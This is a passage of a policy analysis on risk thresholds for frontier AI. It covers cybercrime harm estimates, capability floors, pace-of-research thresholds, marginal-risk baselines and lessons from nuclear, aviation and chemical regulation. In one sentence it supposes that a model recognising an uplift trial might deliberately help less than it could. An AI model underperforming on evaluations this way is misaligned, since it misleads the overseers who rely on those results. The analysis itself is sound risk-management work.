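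This flexibility is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it weakens the argument for setting limits in advance. A company that is allowed to set aside an estimate it distrusts can still decide afterwards that the risk is acceptable. The regulator could prevent some of this if it had a veto whenever a company exceeded its limit, an option Koessler and colleagues mention.

### An estimate for AI-enabled cybercrime

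Anterola and colleagues tried the approach on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. They started from $500 billion a year of cybercrime without AI and divided it among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they assumed how many extra attempts the model would prompt and how often those attempts would succeed. They then multiplied attempts, success rate and harm per success for each kind and added up the results, which gave $67.9 billion of extra harm a year if anyone can buy access.

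They then asked how far the company would have to restrict access to keep the extra harm below a limit. If s is the exposure factor, with public access set at 1, the highest acceptable value is

s = limit ÷ extra harm under public access = $1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.015.

Exposure would therefore have to fall to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. The table shows the results for five kinds of release.

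| Who can use the model | Extra harm a year | Share of the harm under public access |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $135.8 billion | 200% |
| Any paying customer | $67.9 billion | 100% |
| Any paying customer, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | 58% |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | 0.5% |
| The company's own staff | less than $0.01 billion | close to 0 |

Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative and warn against using them for release decisions without independent validation. The baseline alone could be anywhere from $100 billion, which would permit 7.4 per cent exposure, to $1 trillion, which would permit 0.7 per cent. Public access exceeds the limit across this whole range, which they regard as their only firm conclusion about release.

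The result for vetted customers is much less certain because it assumes that vetting cuts the exposure from low-skilled criminals to between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent of its level under public release. At 2 per cent, the extra harm would be about $1.2 billion, which is over the limit. No company has published the data needed to check this assumption, such as how often criminals pass identity checks or get around a model's safeguards.

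The permitted exposure also depends on other assumptions. Anterola and colleagues count no benefit from AI that helps defenders. If such AI cancelled out all the extra low-skilled crime, $18.25 billion of extra harm would remain, and the permitted exposure would rise to 5.5 per cent. They also count harm only from extra attempts. If the model also gave existing attackers the higher success rates assumed for new attempts by low- and mid-level criminals, the same inputs would give about $164 billion of extra harm, and the permitted exposure would fall to 0.6 per cent.

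Anterola and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem with the comparison to $1 billion. Their estimate is a yearly total, while California's figure applies to a single incident. Almost three-quarters of their total comes from crimes such as phishing and simple malware, in which each successful attack costs far less than $1 billion.

The same inputs also give a rough estimate of how often the model would contribute to a catastrophe as the law defines it. The two most damaging kinds of attack cost an average of $3 billion and $10 billion. Under public access, the model would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of these kinds a year, or one every 380 years or so. It would add one attack of the next most damaging kind, which costs $500 million on average, about every three years. Some of these might cost more than a billion dollars, but the inputs include only the average, so they can't be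 used to work out how many. The estimate of $67.9 billion in extra harm is therefore compatible with quite a low chance of a legally defined catastrophe. A company that cut exposure to 1.5 per cent would mostly be preventing crimes too small to meet the legal definition.

These rare attacks are also the least certain part of the estimate. Even without AI, the baseline includes about seven attacks a year that cost billions of dollars each, which seems high. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers for each kind of attack to add up to $500 billion, rather than estimating each one separately.

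### A cyber floor that does not use the estimate

If a company used these dollar figures to place its capability threshold, it would have to restrict models much weaker than Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues test hacking ability with a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps, which Mythos Preview did in 6 of 10 attempts. They estimate that a model that never completes all the steps would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, about 50 times the limit. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that finished in 2 of 10 attempts, would add an estimated $55.9 billion.

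Anterola and colleagues instead propose that all companies share a minimum threshold, which would require extra safeguards once a model could complete the whole test range. They say this threshold would remain valid even if the dollar estimates changed, because no model released before 2026 had completed the range. They also think a first completion is harder to dispute than a chosen success rate such as 5 per cent, because someone would have to defend the choice of rate.

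The floor has a statistical rule that is meant to stop one lucky result from deciding the matter. Testers fix the number of attempts in advance and calculate a confidence interval for the model's true completion rate. The floor applies if the lower end of the interval is above zero. But with one success in n attempts, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval they specify is

1 − 0.975^(1/n)

This is above zero for any n (0.25 per cent with ten attempts), so a single success always triggers the floor. The rule is therefore equivalent to checking whether the model ever finished.

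Acting on a single success is reasonable, since a model that has taken over the network once has shown that it can. But this effectively makes the number of attempts part of the threshold. A model that finishes 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of triggering the floor in ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. Failure in all ten attempts is weak evidence of safety, because the 95 per cent confidence interval would still include a true completion rate as high as 31 per cent. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that models got further through the range when they could process more text, with no sign of levelling off, so the floor specifies a computing budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

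A common floor would have covered both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI applied its safeguards for dangerous hacking ability to GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview did better on the test but triggered no hacking threshold, because Anthropic's policy did not have one. The floor is less useful for telling more advanced models apart once they can all finish the range. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose higher floors for models that find unknown software flaws or break into well-defended networks by themselves, but they have worked these out in less detail.

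### Why the method gave no floor for biology

Analysts of cybercrime can compare at least some of their assumptions with crime reports and the results of simulated attacks, but Anterola and colleagues could not check any of their three inputs for biological weapons. The number of sophisticated attempts in modern times is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these inputs, but there are no past attacks to test their estimates against.

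They also found no test that could serve the same purpose as the hacking range. A suitable test would cover the whole process, leave room for better models to score higher, and give results that other laboratories could reproduce. The closest are Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts. One model multiplied scores by 1.82 and a later one by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. The next model helped slightly less. Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance, and a model that recognised the trial might have helped less than it could.

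Knowledge tests are a poor substitute because an attack needs practical skills as well as information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of working out a plan and a 1 per cent chance of carrying it out, which gives a 0.5 per cent chance overall. Perfect information would raise the overall chance only to 1 per cent, but help that raised the chance of carrying out the plan to 10 per cent would raise the overall chance to 5 per cent. Anterola and colleagues would therefore count only help with the practical stages. They warn that laboratory automation is already making those stages easier, so a model's weakness there may not protect against attacks for long.

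They describe a floor that might apply, once experts have estimated the missing values, if a model doubled an attacker's chance of success in at least a tenth of simulated scenarios. This would detect a large change, but doubling a chance of one in a billion matters much less than doubling a chance of one in a hundred. Koessler and colleagues make the same point by noting that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks. To set the floor by risk, a regulator would still need to know roughly how likely attacks were without AI.

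The floor would also leave out many incidents that California counts as catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues designed it for mass-casualty attacks, while the law applies to incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### A threshold for the pace of AI research

For AI that automates AI research, which has no precedent and no single path to harm, Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of progress instead of expected harm. Faster progress would give defenders less time to prepare and researchers less time to understand each new model. They measure this pace with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests.

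Suppose a company's newest model scores C₂ on the index, and an earlier one, released t years before, scored C₁. The company's pace is

(C₂ − C₁) / t

The threshold applies if, over at least three months, a company's score on the index rises at least five times as fast as its past trend. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, compared with 145 for a model released 134 days earlier, which is a pace of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's trend in 2024 and early 2025 was 16.4 points a year, so the pace had risen by a factor of 2.7, well short of five.

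OpenAI's own threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, while Anthropic's requires double the usual pace. Anterola and colleagues treat these as roughly equivalent. Three months at five times the normal pace produces 15 months of progress, a gain of 12 months, and a year at double the pace also gains 12 months. But the two thresholds would not apply to the same companies. A company progressing steadily at double the trend would meet Anthropic's threshold but never the proposed one.

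A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, so the measurement would work better if auditors could see when each model finished training. The index does not show why progress sped up, either. A company might have bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues argue that rapid progress deserves extra precautions whatever its cause. Their argument is reasonable for a threshold that triggers more scrutiny, but it does not show that progress becomes dangerous at five times the trend rather than at three.

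### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

All these estimates measure a model's marginal risk, which is the difference in harm between a world with the model and a world without it. That difference depends heavily on what else exists in the world without the model. Anterola and colleagues use a world with no AI-assisted crime as their baseline for Mythos Preview. If criminals could already use a model as capable as GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview would add $12 billion of harm instead of $67.9 billion, and the permitted exposure would rise from 1.5 to 8.3 per cent for the same model.

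Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that AI developers use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. They warn that a moving baseline can let the total risk grow without anyone noticing. Suppose each new model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the models already available. After 20 releases, the yearly chance could be 2 percentage points higher, even though every company kept to the limit. If the baseline were fixed at the start, all 20 models together could add no more than 1 in 1,000.

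European transport regulators make a similar comparison when they require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. The analogy with AI is imperfect because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model may add to the risk from models that people already use.

Companies have some reason to care about marginal risk, because withholding a model prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both took competitors into account. Anthropic said, in a policy it has since rewritten, that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent protection.

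However, every company can make the same argument. If three developers offer equally dangerous models and any one would be enough for an attacker, each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though withdrawing all three models would remove the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, because each may then behave recklessly in the belief that the others will.

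Marginal risk can therefore help one company judge what its own restraint would achieve. A regulator whose rules bind every developer can change what all of them do at once, so it should compare the total risk with a fixed baseline.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes one part of the compromise a formal commitment. Companies can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by signing the code or in another way. The European Commission's power to enforce those duties was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

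The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, which the law treats as posing "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the code must specify criteria for how much of this risk is acceptable, and use them to decide whether to develop, sell or use a model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies do this by defining risk tiers in advance. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities. A company compares its risk estimates with these tiers and should release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable.

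Setting tiers in advance makes it harder for a company to relax its standards just before a release. But the code lets each company choose how much risk to accept, so two companies could accept very different levels and both comply. A company could also define its tiers by capability without deciding what probability of harm each tier implies.

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is stricter about methods. It says companies will often have to use at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This exception resembles the inability argument, since a company can do less work if it shows its model is too weak to be dangerous.

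### Whether companies say how much risk they accept

The ratings by Stelling and colleagues show how far companies are from the first step of the compromise. Meta scored 22 per cent for stating how much risk it would tolerate, OpenAI scored 16, xAI scored 13, and the other nine companies scored below 10. Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI sets a severity threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, but does not say what probability of such an event it would accept. None of the 12 companies combined severity with probability or described a process for deciding how much risk to accept.

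The companies also set no numerical targets for how well their safeguards must work. Stelling and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help succeed. Without such targets and the data to check them, a regulator could not tell whether a company had cut exposure to 1.5 per cent of its public level or only to 15 per cent.

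The scores partly reflect what the researchers think a good policy should contain. They drew their criteria from a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had earlier proposed with others. That framework asks companies to express their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, so a company that considers such numbers misleading would score badly even if its safeguards were strong.

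Still, a company can decide how much risk it would accept before it knows how dangerous its models are, so uncertain risk estimates are a poor reason for having no risk threshold. Dutch engineers had to estimate how likely a flood was, but the government could decide how often it would accept one without waiting for a perfect estimate. If an AI company published its risk threshold, outsiders could at least ask whether its capability thresholds were set at roughly the right level.

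## Limits based on accident probabilities in nuclear power and aviation

American nuclear regulators adopted their final goals for limiting accident risk only in 1986, about three decades after they began approving power reactors. In the 1950s they were in much the same position as AI regulators are now. A reactor accident could plausibly kill thousands of people, regulators had little operating experience, and nobody knew how to calculate the chance of a disaster.

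### The maximum credible accident

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States until Congress abolished it in 1974 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes the early approach. In 1956 the AEC told Congress that designers had to recognise every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, reduce the probability of such accidents to "an acceptable minimum", and protect the public if one happened anyway. The AEC put no number on the acceptable minimum because operating experience and safety analysis had not advanced far enough for anyone to estimate one.

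Engineers designed nuclear plants around a maximum credible accident, the worst accident they considered believable. They assumed that it would happen and unfold badly, then calculated how much radiation people living nearby would receive. The choice of accident rested on an implicit judgement of probability, so nobody had to state or defend a figure. Engineers also relied on defence in depth, building several independent barriers so that the public stays safe if one fails.

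The Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 report *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740, modelled a typical reactor that lost its coolant, emergency cooling and containment building together. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the study, which Congress had requested while preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, it estimated up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* adds 43,000 injuries.

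The AEC polled experts on how likely an accident killing 3,400 people was. They put it at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but the AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. The case for accepting reactors depended heavily on that guess. At one in a million, the expected toll is 0.0034 deaths a year for each reactor, but at one in 500 it would be almost seven.

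### The 25 rem reference dose

In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) included a dose of 25 rem in its rule on where companies could build reactors. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some people at the AEC worried that the industry was too young for such criteria to be fixed in law. The AEC went ahead with a method that broadly matched how it was already approving sites, so the 25 rem figure reflected existing practice more than any calculation of tolerable risk.

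The rule allowed a radiation dose of 25 rem (250 mSv in modern units) to a person who stood at the edge of the plant's exclusion area for the first two hours of the accident. It allowed the same dose to a person who stood at the outer edge of the thinly populated zone around the plant for the whole accident. A separate figure of 300 rem (3 Sv) applied to the thyroid, which absorbs radioactive iodine.

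The 25 rem figure is 250 times today's yearly limit for the public. According to a footnote to the rule, the AEC meant it as a reference value for comparing sites, to be applied to accidents of exceedingly low probability, and not as an acceptable emergency dose.

With ICRP's later coefficient of 0.05 per sievert, a dose of 250 mSv (25 rem) carries about a 1.25 per cent chance of a fatal cancer. If the accident has a yearly probability of one in a million, the neighbour's added risk is about 1 in 80 million a year. If the probability is one in 500, the added risk is 1 in 40,000, well above the 1 in 100,000 that ICRP now accepts for accidents. The AEC could defend 25 rem only if accidents were exceedingly rare, and in 1962 it had no way to check whether they were.

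AI companies' capability thresholds also rest on unstated probabilities, but the AEC at least said in its footnote that its number depended on one.

### Early estimates and Farmer's curve

The AEC tried to replace its guess in 1964, when Congress asked for an update of WASH-740. Reactors were larger by then, so the estimated consequences were worse, perhaps 45,000 deaths. To put them in perspective, the AEC hired a consultancy to estimate the probability. From very limited operating data, the consultancy concluded only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two accidents a year among 1,000 reactors.

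Another estimate, based on both judgement and failure data, put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. Wellock reports that the regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

The reactor manufacturers' estimates were no more reliable. In 1969, experts began to dispute how often a reactor would fail to shut itself down after a routine disturbance, such as a loss of the water that carries away its heat. General Electric claimed the odds were less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts, and Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, accused the company of using "fake probabilities". A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor, so an estimate that assumed the relays would fail independently was bound to be far too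 low.

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, objected in 1967 that the choice of design-basis accidents was arbitrary. Engineers had to protect fully against any accident on the list but could ignore one that was slightly less believable. He proposed plotting the whole range of accidents, with the frequency of each against the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. A plant would be acceptable if all its accidents fell below a limit line.

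The simplest such line keeps the product of frequency and release size constant, so a release ten times as large must be ten times as rare. Farmer believed that people dislike one large accident more than many small ones, so his line required large releases to be rarer still. If the permitted frequency were inversely proportional to the release size raised to the power of 1.5, for example, a release ten times as large would have to be about 32 times as rare. The frequency-graded dose limits in Britain and Switzerland follow the same basic idea.

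The NRC's advisory committee later suggested a milder adjustment, which raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people quickly would then count as about 4,000 deaths. AI regulators could apply either method to catastrophic incidents, but they would have to choose the exponent by judgement.

While the dispute over shutdown failures continued, the AEC's staff wrote down an informal goal of no more than one major accident per million reactor-years, with any single kind of accident contributing no more than a tenth of that. Nobody could verify such a goal from experience. To be 95 per cent confident that one kind of accident met its limit, 1,000 reactors would have to run for about 30,000 years without an accident of that kind.

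The goal also depended on what counted as a major accident. In 1973 the staff applied the one-in-a-million figure to accidents that exceeded the siting doses of 25 rem, or 300 rem to the thyroid. Three years later the advisory committee kept the figure but applied it to accidents as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, so many smaller accidents no longer counted.

### The Reactor Safety Study

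The AEC commissioned another attempt in 1972, partly because other agencies were pressing it to justify its claims. The AEC left the worst accidents out of its environmental assessments because it considered them incredible, and officials at the President's Council on Environmental Quality responded that "they should tell the world why they think so". Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the new study, which eventually employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars.

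The team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the part failures and human errors that could cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, emergency cooling fails in one of every 100 such breaks, and the containment fails in a tenth of the resulting meltdowns. The core would then melt once in 100,000 reactor-years, and a large release would happen once in a million reactor-years.

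The fault trees combine failure rates for pumps, valves, switches and power supplies to calculate the probability that emergency cooling fails. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) has one appendix on these failure data and another on common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables several parts at once.

The AEC's leaders expected the study to confirm the old figure of one in a million. The study's 1974 draft put the overall accident probability at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, about 60 times higher. Most of the risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures, and relatively little from the dramatic accidents that plants had to be built to withstand. According to Wellock, the study identified key weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which part of a Pennsylvania reactor's core melted.

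The study presented its results with too much confidence. Its summary, published by the NRC, claimed that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to cause large numbers of deaths. The comparison counted only deaths soon after a reactor accident and left out cancers that appeared years later. It also mixed well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with very uncertain ones.

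A review group that the NRC appointed in 1977 could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. But it concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated", according to a University of Victoria summary. The NRC partly rejected the study in 1979.

The study was therefore more useful for deciding which failures to fix than for judging whether a plant met a limit. If the true probability could be ten times higher or lower than 1 in 17,000, it could be anywhere from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 170,000, and a regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would not know whether the plant complied. The regulator would still have good reason to improve operator training and look for parts that could fail together.

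### The 0.1 per cent rule

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It then published a draft for comment, tried out a revised version for two years, and adopted its final safety goals in August 1986.

The goals start with two qualitative statements. Under the first, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. Under the second, their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other practical ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. This comparison takes the benefits of nuclear power into account, since closing a reactor may mean burning more coal. The NRC's advisory committee had estimated that pollution from coal would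 kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity.

To give "no significant risk" a number, the NRC compared reactors with other causes of death. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person living within a mile of the plant, should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation, for people within ten miles, should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. If ordinary accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the limit for prompt deaths is

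0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year.

For cancer, *Evaluation Guidelines For Public Protection From Radiation*, a table from a Department of Energy standard, uses a background rate of 200 deaths per 100,000 people a year. This gives

0.001 × 200/100,000 = 2 in a million a year.

The cancer limit is close to the 5 in a million that ICRP derived from routine doses, but neither calculation shows that the risk is tolerable. The NRC chose 0.1 per cent because it thought people living near a plant would then have no special reason to worry. It also said that a higher ratio would not necessarily be significant, and many industry commenters preferred 1 per cent. Oddly, a limit set as a share of other risks also rises if the roads become more dangerous.

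The strictness of the limit depends as much on the size of the area as on the percentage. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, an area 25 times as large as the one within ten miles. Most of the significant exposure would occur within ten miles, so including people farther away could greatly lower the average. The final version used a smaller area, which made the limit stricter for most sites without changing the 0.1 per cent.

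Like ICRP's risk constraint, the goal limits the risk to each person regardless of how many people are at risk, so it would be weak protection against AI catastrophes.

The NRC also left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It said it would do everything necessary to keep them very low, but set no numerical limit. Many of the AI catastrophes that worry regulators involve deliberate misuse, and the American nuclear goals offer no example of a probability limit for that kind of risk.

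### Predicted and actual core damage

The NRC's 1983 policy included a guideline of less than one large-scale core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, or about one a century for 100 reactors. The 1986 policy dropped this figure from the formal goals, though the advisory committee continued to recommend it.

Operating experience now allows a rough check of these estimates. By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year implies about 1.2 core-damage accidents over that period. There were three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, not counting accidents at small early reactors. If accidents happen independently, the chance of at least three would be about 12 per cent, so the record suggests that the estimate was too low but does not refute it. Under the old expert figure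 of one in a million, the chance of at least three would be about one in a million, which makes that figure untenable for core damage.

The three accidents damaged five cores, because one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima. At 1 in 17,000, the probability of five damaged cores would be below 1 per cent if the reactors were independent. An analysis of one reactor at a time could not show how likely a single flood was to damage several.

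These comparisons are crude because the Reactor Safety Study covered American plants, while Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. The American record of one such accident in nearly 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with the study, which implies about a one in four chance of at least one accident over that many reactor-years. Operators also changed their plants after each accident, so the past rate may not apply to today's reactors.

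Estimates for individual plants are even harder to check. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry, found a 13-fold difference between the calculated risks of two nearly identical plants. A recalculation cut the difference to twofold, which suggests that the original gap came more from the analysis than from the plants.

### Why the older rules remained

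Under the NRC's 1986 policy, the safety goals do not replace the agency's regulations and cannot be the sole basis for a licensing decision. A plant must still meet the rules on design-basis accidents, and an estimate of its risk may count as one factor in a decision. The goals have mostly influenced how the NRC judges its own rules. The NRC says the policy, though not a regulation, shaped the guidelines the agency uses to decide whether existing plants need improvements.

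In 1987 the advisory committee said the NRC should not judge particular plants by the goals, because data varied, parts of the physics were poorly understood, and every analysis would inevitably leave something out. It recommended safety margins in the regulations to allow for these errors, but still thought staff would make more consistent decisions with the goals than without them.

The older rules also protect against mistakes in the estimates. In the late 1960s General Electric argued that the AEC could relax its requirements for containment buildings if emergency cooling was reliable enough. If the company believed that cooling failed one time in 10,000 when the true rate was one in 100, a plant that depended on cooling alone would be 100 times as dangerous as planned. A containment that held in nine out of ten meltdowns would remove most of the added danger, even if nobody knew about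 the mistake. The AEC refused to relax the requirements because it wanted barriers that worked in different ways.

The committee kept this division in its own proposal, which said that core melts should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years and that fewer than one in ten should lead to a large release. A plant that barely met both targets would have a large release once in 100,000 reactor-years. That is ten times the NRC's proposed guideline of one in a million, so a plant could meet both targets and still exceed the guideline.

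Recent reforms have kept the 25 rem figure. Part 53, a new set of reactor licensing rules, was in the regulations by May 2026. Its text, as copied by CustomsMobile, applies 25 rem at both boundaries and repeats the warning that the figure is not an acceptable emergency dose. In 2019 the NRC received a petition to let operators adopt 10 rem instead, at the boundaries and in the control room.

A separate NRC proposal from 2026 would revise the general radiation protection standards to remove what the agency considers unnecessary conservatism about very low doses and to give operators more flexibility. It shows that regulators can reopen a limit after decades of experience, but doses that low have little bearing on how likely a reactor accident is.

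### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators could start from a record of accidents. In the 1960s, British officials preparing safety standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that failures in aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of them. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how these figures led to the limit that manufacturers still use:

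1 in a million × 10 per cent = 1 in 10 million flight hours for all system failures together.

Checking that the total for a whole aircraft stayed below this limit proved impractical. The officials therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion flight hours.

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as losing all control of the rudder, and may have several causes. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. Its current guidance classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The guidance sets looser limits for less serious failures.

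| Worst effect of the failure | Average probability allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Discomfort or slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Large loss of safety margin, or death or serious injury of a few people other than the crew | about 1 in 10 million |
| Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

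The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a higher rate. It attributes about four accidents per 10 million hours to aircraft systems, which implies an overall rate of four per million. Regulators chose a limit of one per 10 million because they wanted flying to become safer. The limit therefore required a fourfold improvement in the federation's account, whereas in the FAA's it only matched the existing record.

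The assumption of 100 conditions is the weakest part of the derivation. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have a total rate of one per million hours, ten times the target. The limit for a single condition can also seem safer than it is. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A failure condition at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of happening in that time. With 100 such conditions, the fleet would have about nine catastrophes on average.

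The FAA says that its probability limits are not goals or predictions for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed with these limits, together with engineering rules, have achieved acceptable safety in service. One of those rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. If experience indicates that such a failure can happen, a calculated probability of less than one in a billion may not satisfy the FAA.

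The FAA does not require a probability where nobody can estimate one. It considers crew errors infeasible to quantify. It also exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability rule because too many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation. For that equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Manufacturers likewise manage the risk of errors in aircraft software through checks on how they develop it.

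### What the two industries had that AI lacks

Nobody could confirm a rate of one in a billion per flight hour by flying an aircraft, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers can instead measure how often individual parts fail. If 100 copies of a valve run for 10,000 hours each and ten fail, the failure rate is about one in 100,000 hours. Two such valves that fail independently would both fail in the same one-hour flight about once in 10 billion flights. Nuclear analysts use the same method, but a single cause can make several parts fail together, which makes the calculated rate less reliable.

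An AI model has no obvious counterpart to the valve. Developers can count how often a safety filter fails a test, but the count depends on which requests they try, and attackers will look for requests they didn't try. Developers also can't divide the model itself into parts with separate failure rates and add up the ways it might help someone cause a catastrophe.

Stable designs also helped. An aircraft type may fly for decades, and the FAA lets manufacturers use experience with similar systems if they account for differences in design and use. When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, it must at least assess how the change affects the earlier safety analysis. AI developers release new models within months of each other, and data on an older model's failures may not apply to a new one with different abilities. The closest AI equivalent to a stable design would be a model that stayed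 in use without further training or new tools.

Aviation regulators had accident data before they set their limit, while American nuclear regulators set a dose first and estimated the accident's probability later. The AEC wrote the 25 rem dose into law 13 years before the Reactor Safety Study appeared. The 1986 goals came after that study, but the 0.1 per cent rule is based on death rates from accidents and cancer, not reactor data, and those rates were known when the AEC wrote its first siting rule. The NRC needed reactor data only to judge whether plants met the goal.

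AI regulators could likewise set a goal before they have the data. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that they should, because AI companies now set the tolerances themselves. In nuclear power, by contrast, the paper says thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation. The public workshops and trial period of the 1980s fit that description, but the AEC had earlier withheld its worst estimates from the public and treated the Reactor Safety Study partly as public relations. The safety goals came only after Congress had separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion and a serious accident had damaged public trust.

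The FAA's treatment of new kinds of aircraft equipment offers a more practical precedent. A manufacturer without enough data must make its analysis or design more conservative. Data from service may later justify relaxing some precautions, for example by having mechanics inspect the equipment less often. An AI developer could similarly begin with vetted users and widen access as evidence accumulated. But a failed part behaves much the same whoever owns the aircraft, while vetted users are less likely than the general public to attempt an attack. A good record under restricted access would therefore provide little evidence about what criminals would do with the model after a public release.

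## Limits set without accident probabilities in other industries

An American factory that keeps more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine in one process must plan for a major release, even if its tanks are new and have never leaked. Regulators and engineers have also set, or tried to set, limits for aircraft software, laboratories, dams and spacecraft without using the probability of an accident. Some of these limits have lasted for decades, while probabilities have replaced others.

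### Threshold quantities for chemicals

In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people living nearby. Congress later ordered the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list chemicals that could kill or injure people in an accident and to set a threshold quantity for each. A site that holds more than the threshold quantity of a listed chemical must assess what a release would do, run a prevention programme and plan its emergency response.

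EPA's *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994) ranks toxic chemicals by how poisonous they are and how readily they spread through the air, and gives chemicals with similar scores the same threshold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *List of Regulated Toxic Substances and Threshold Quantities for Accidental Release Prevention* (2003) sets the threshold at 2,500 pounds for diborane, a very toxic gas, and 20,000 pounds for chloroform. The ranking has a scientific basis, but the lowest and highest thresholds come from ordinary practice. The lowest, 500 pounds, is about what a drum holds, and the highest, 20,000 pounds, is a typical quantity for a site to handle.

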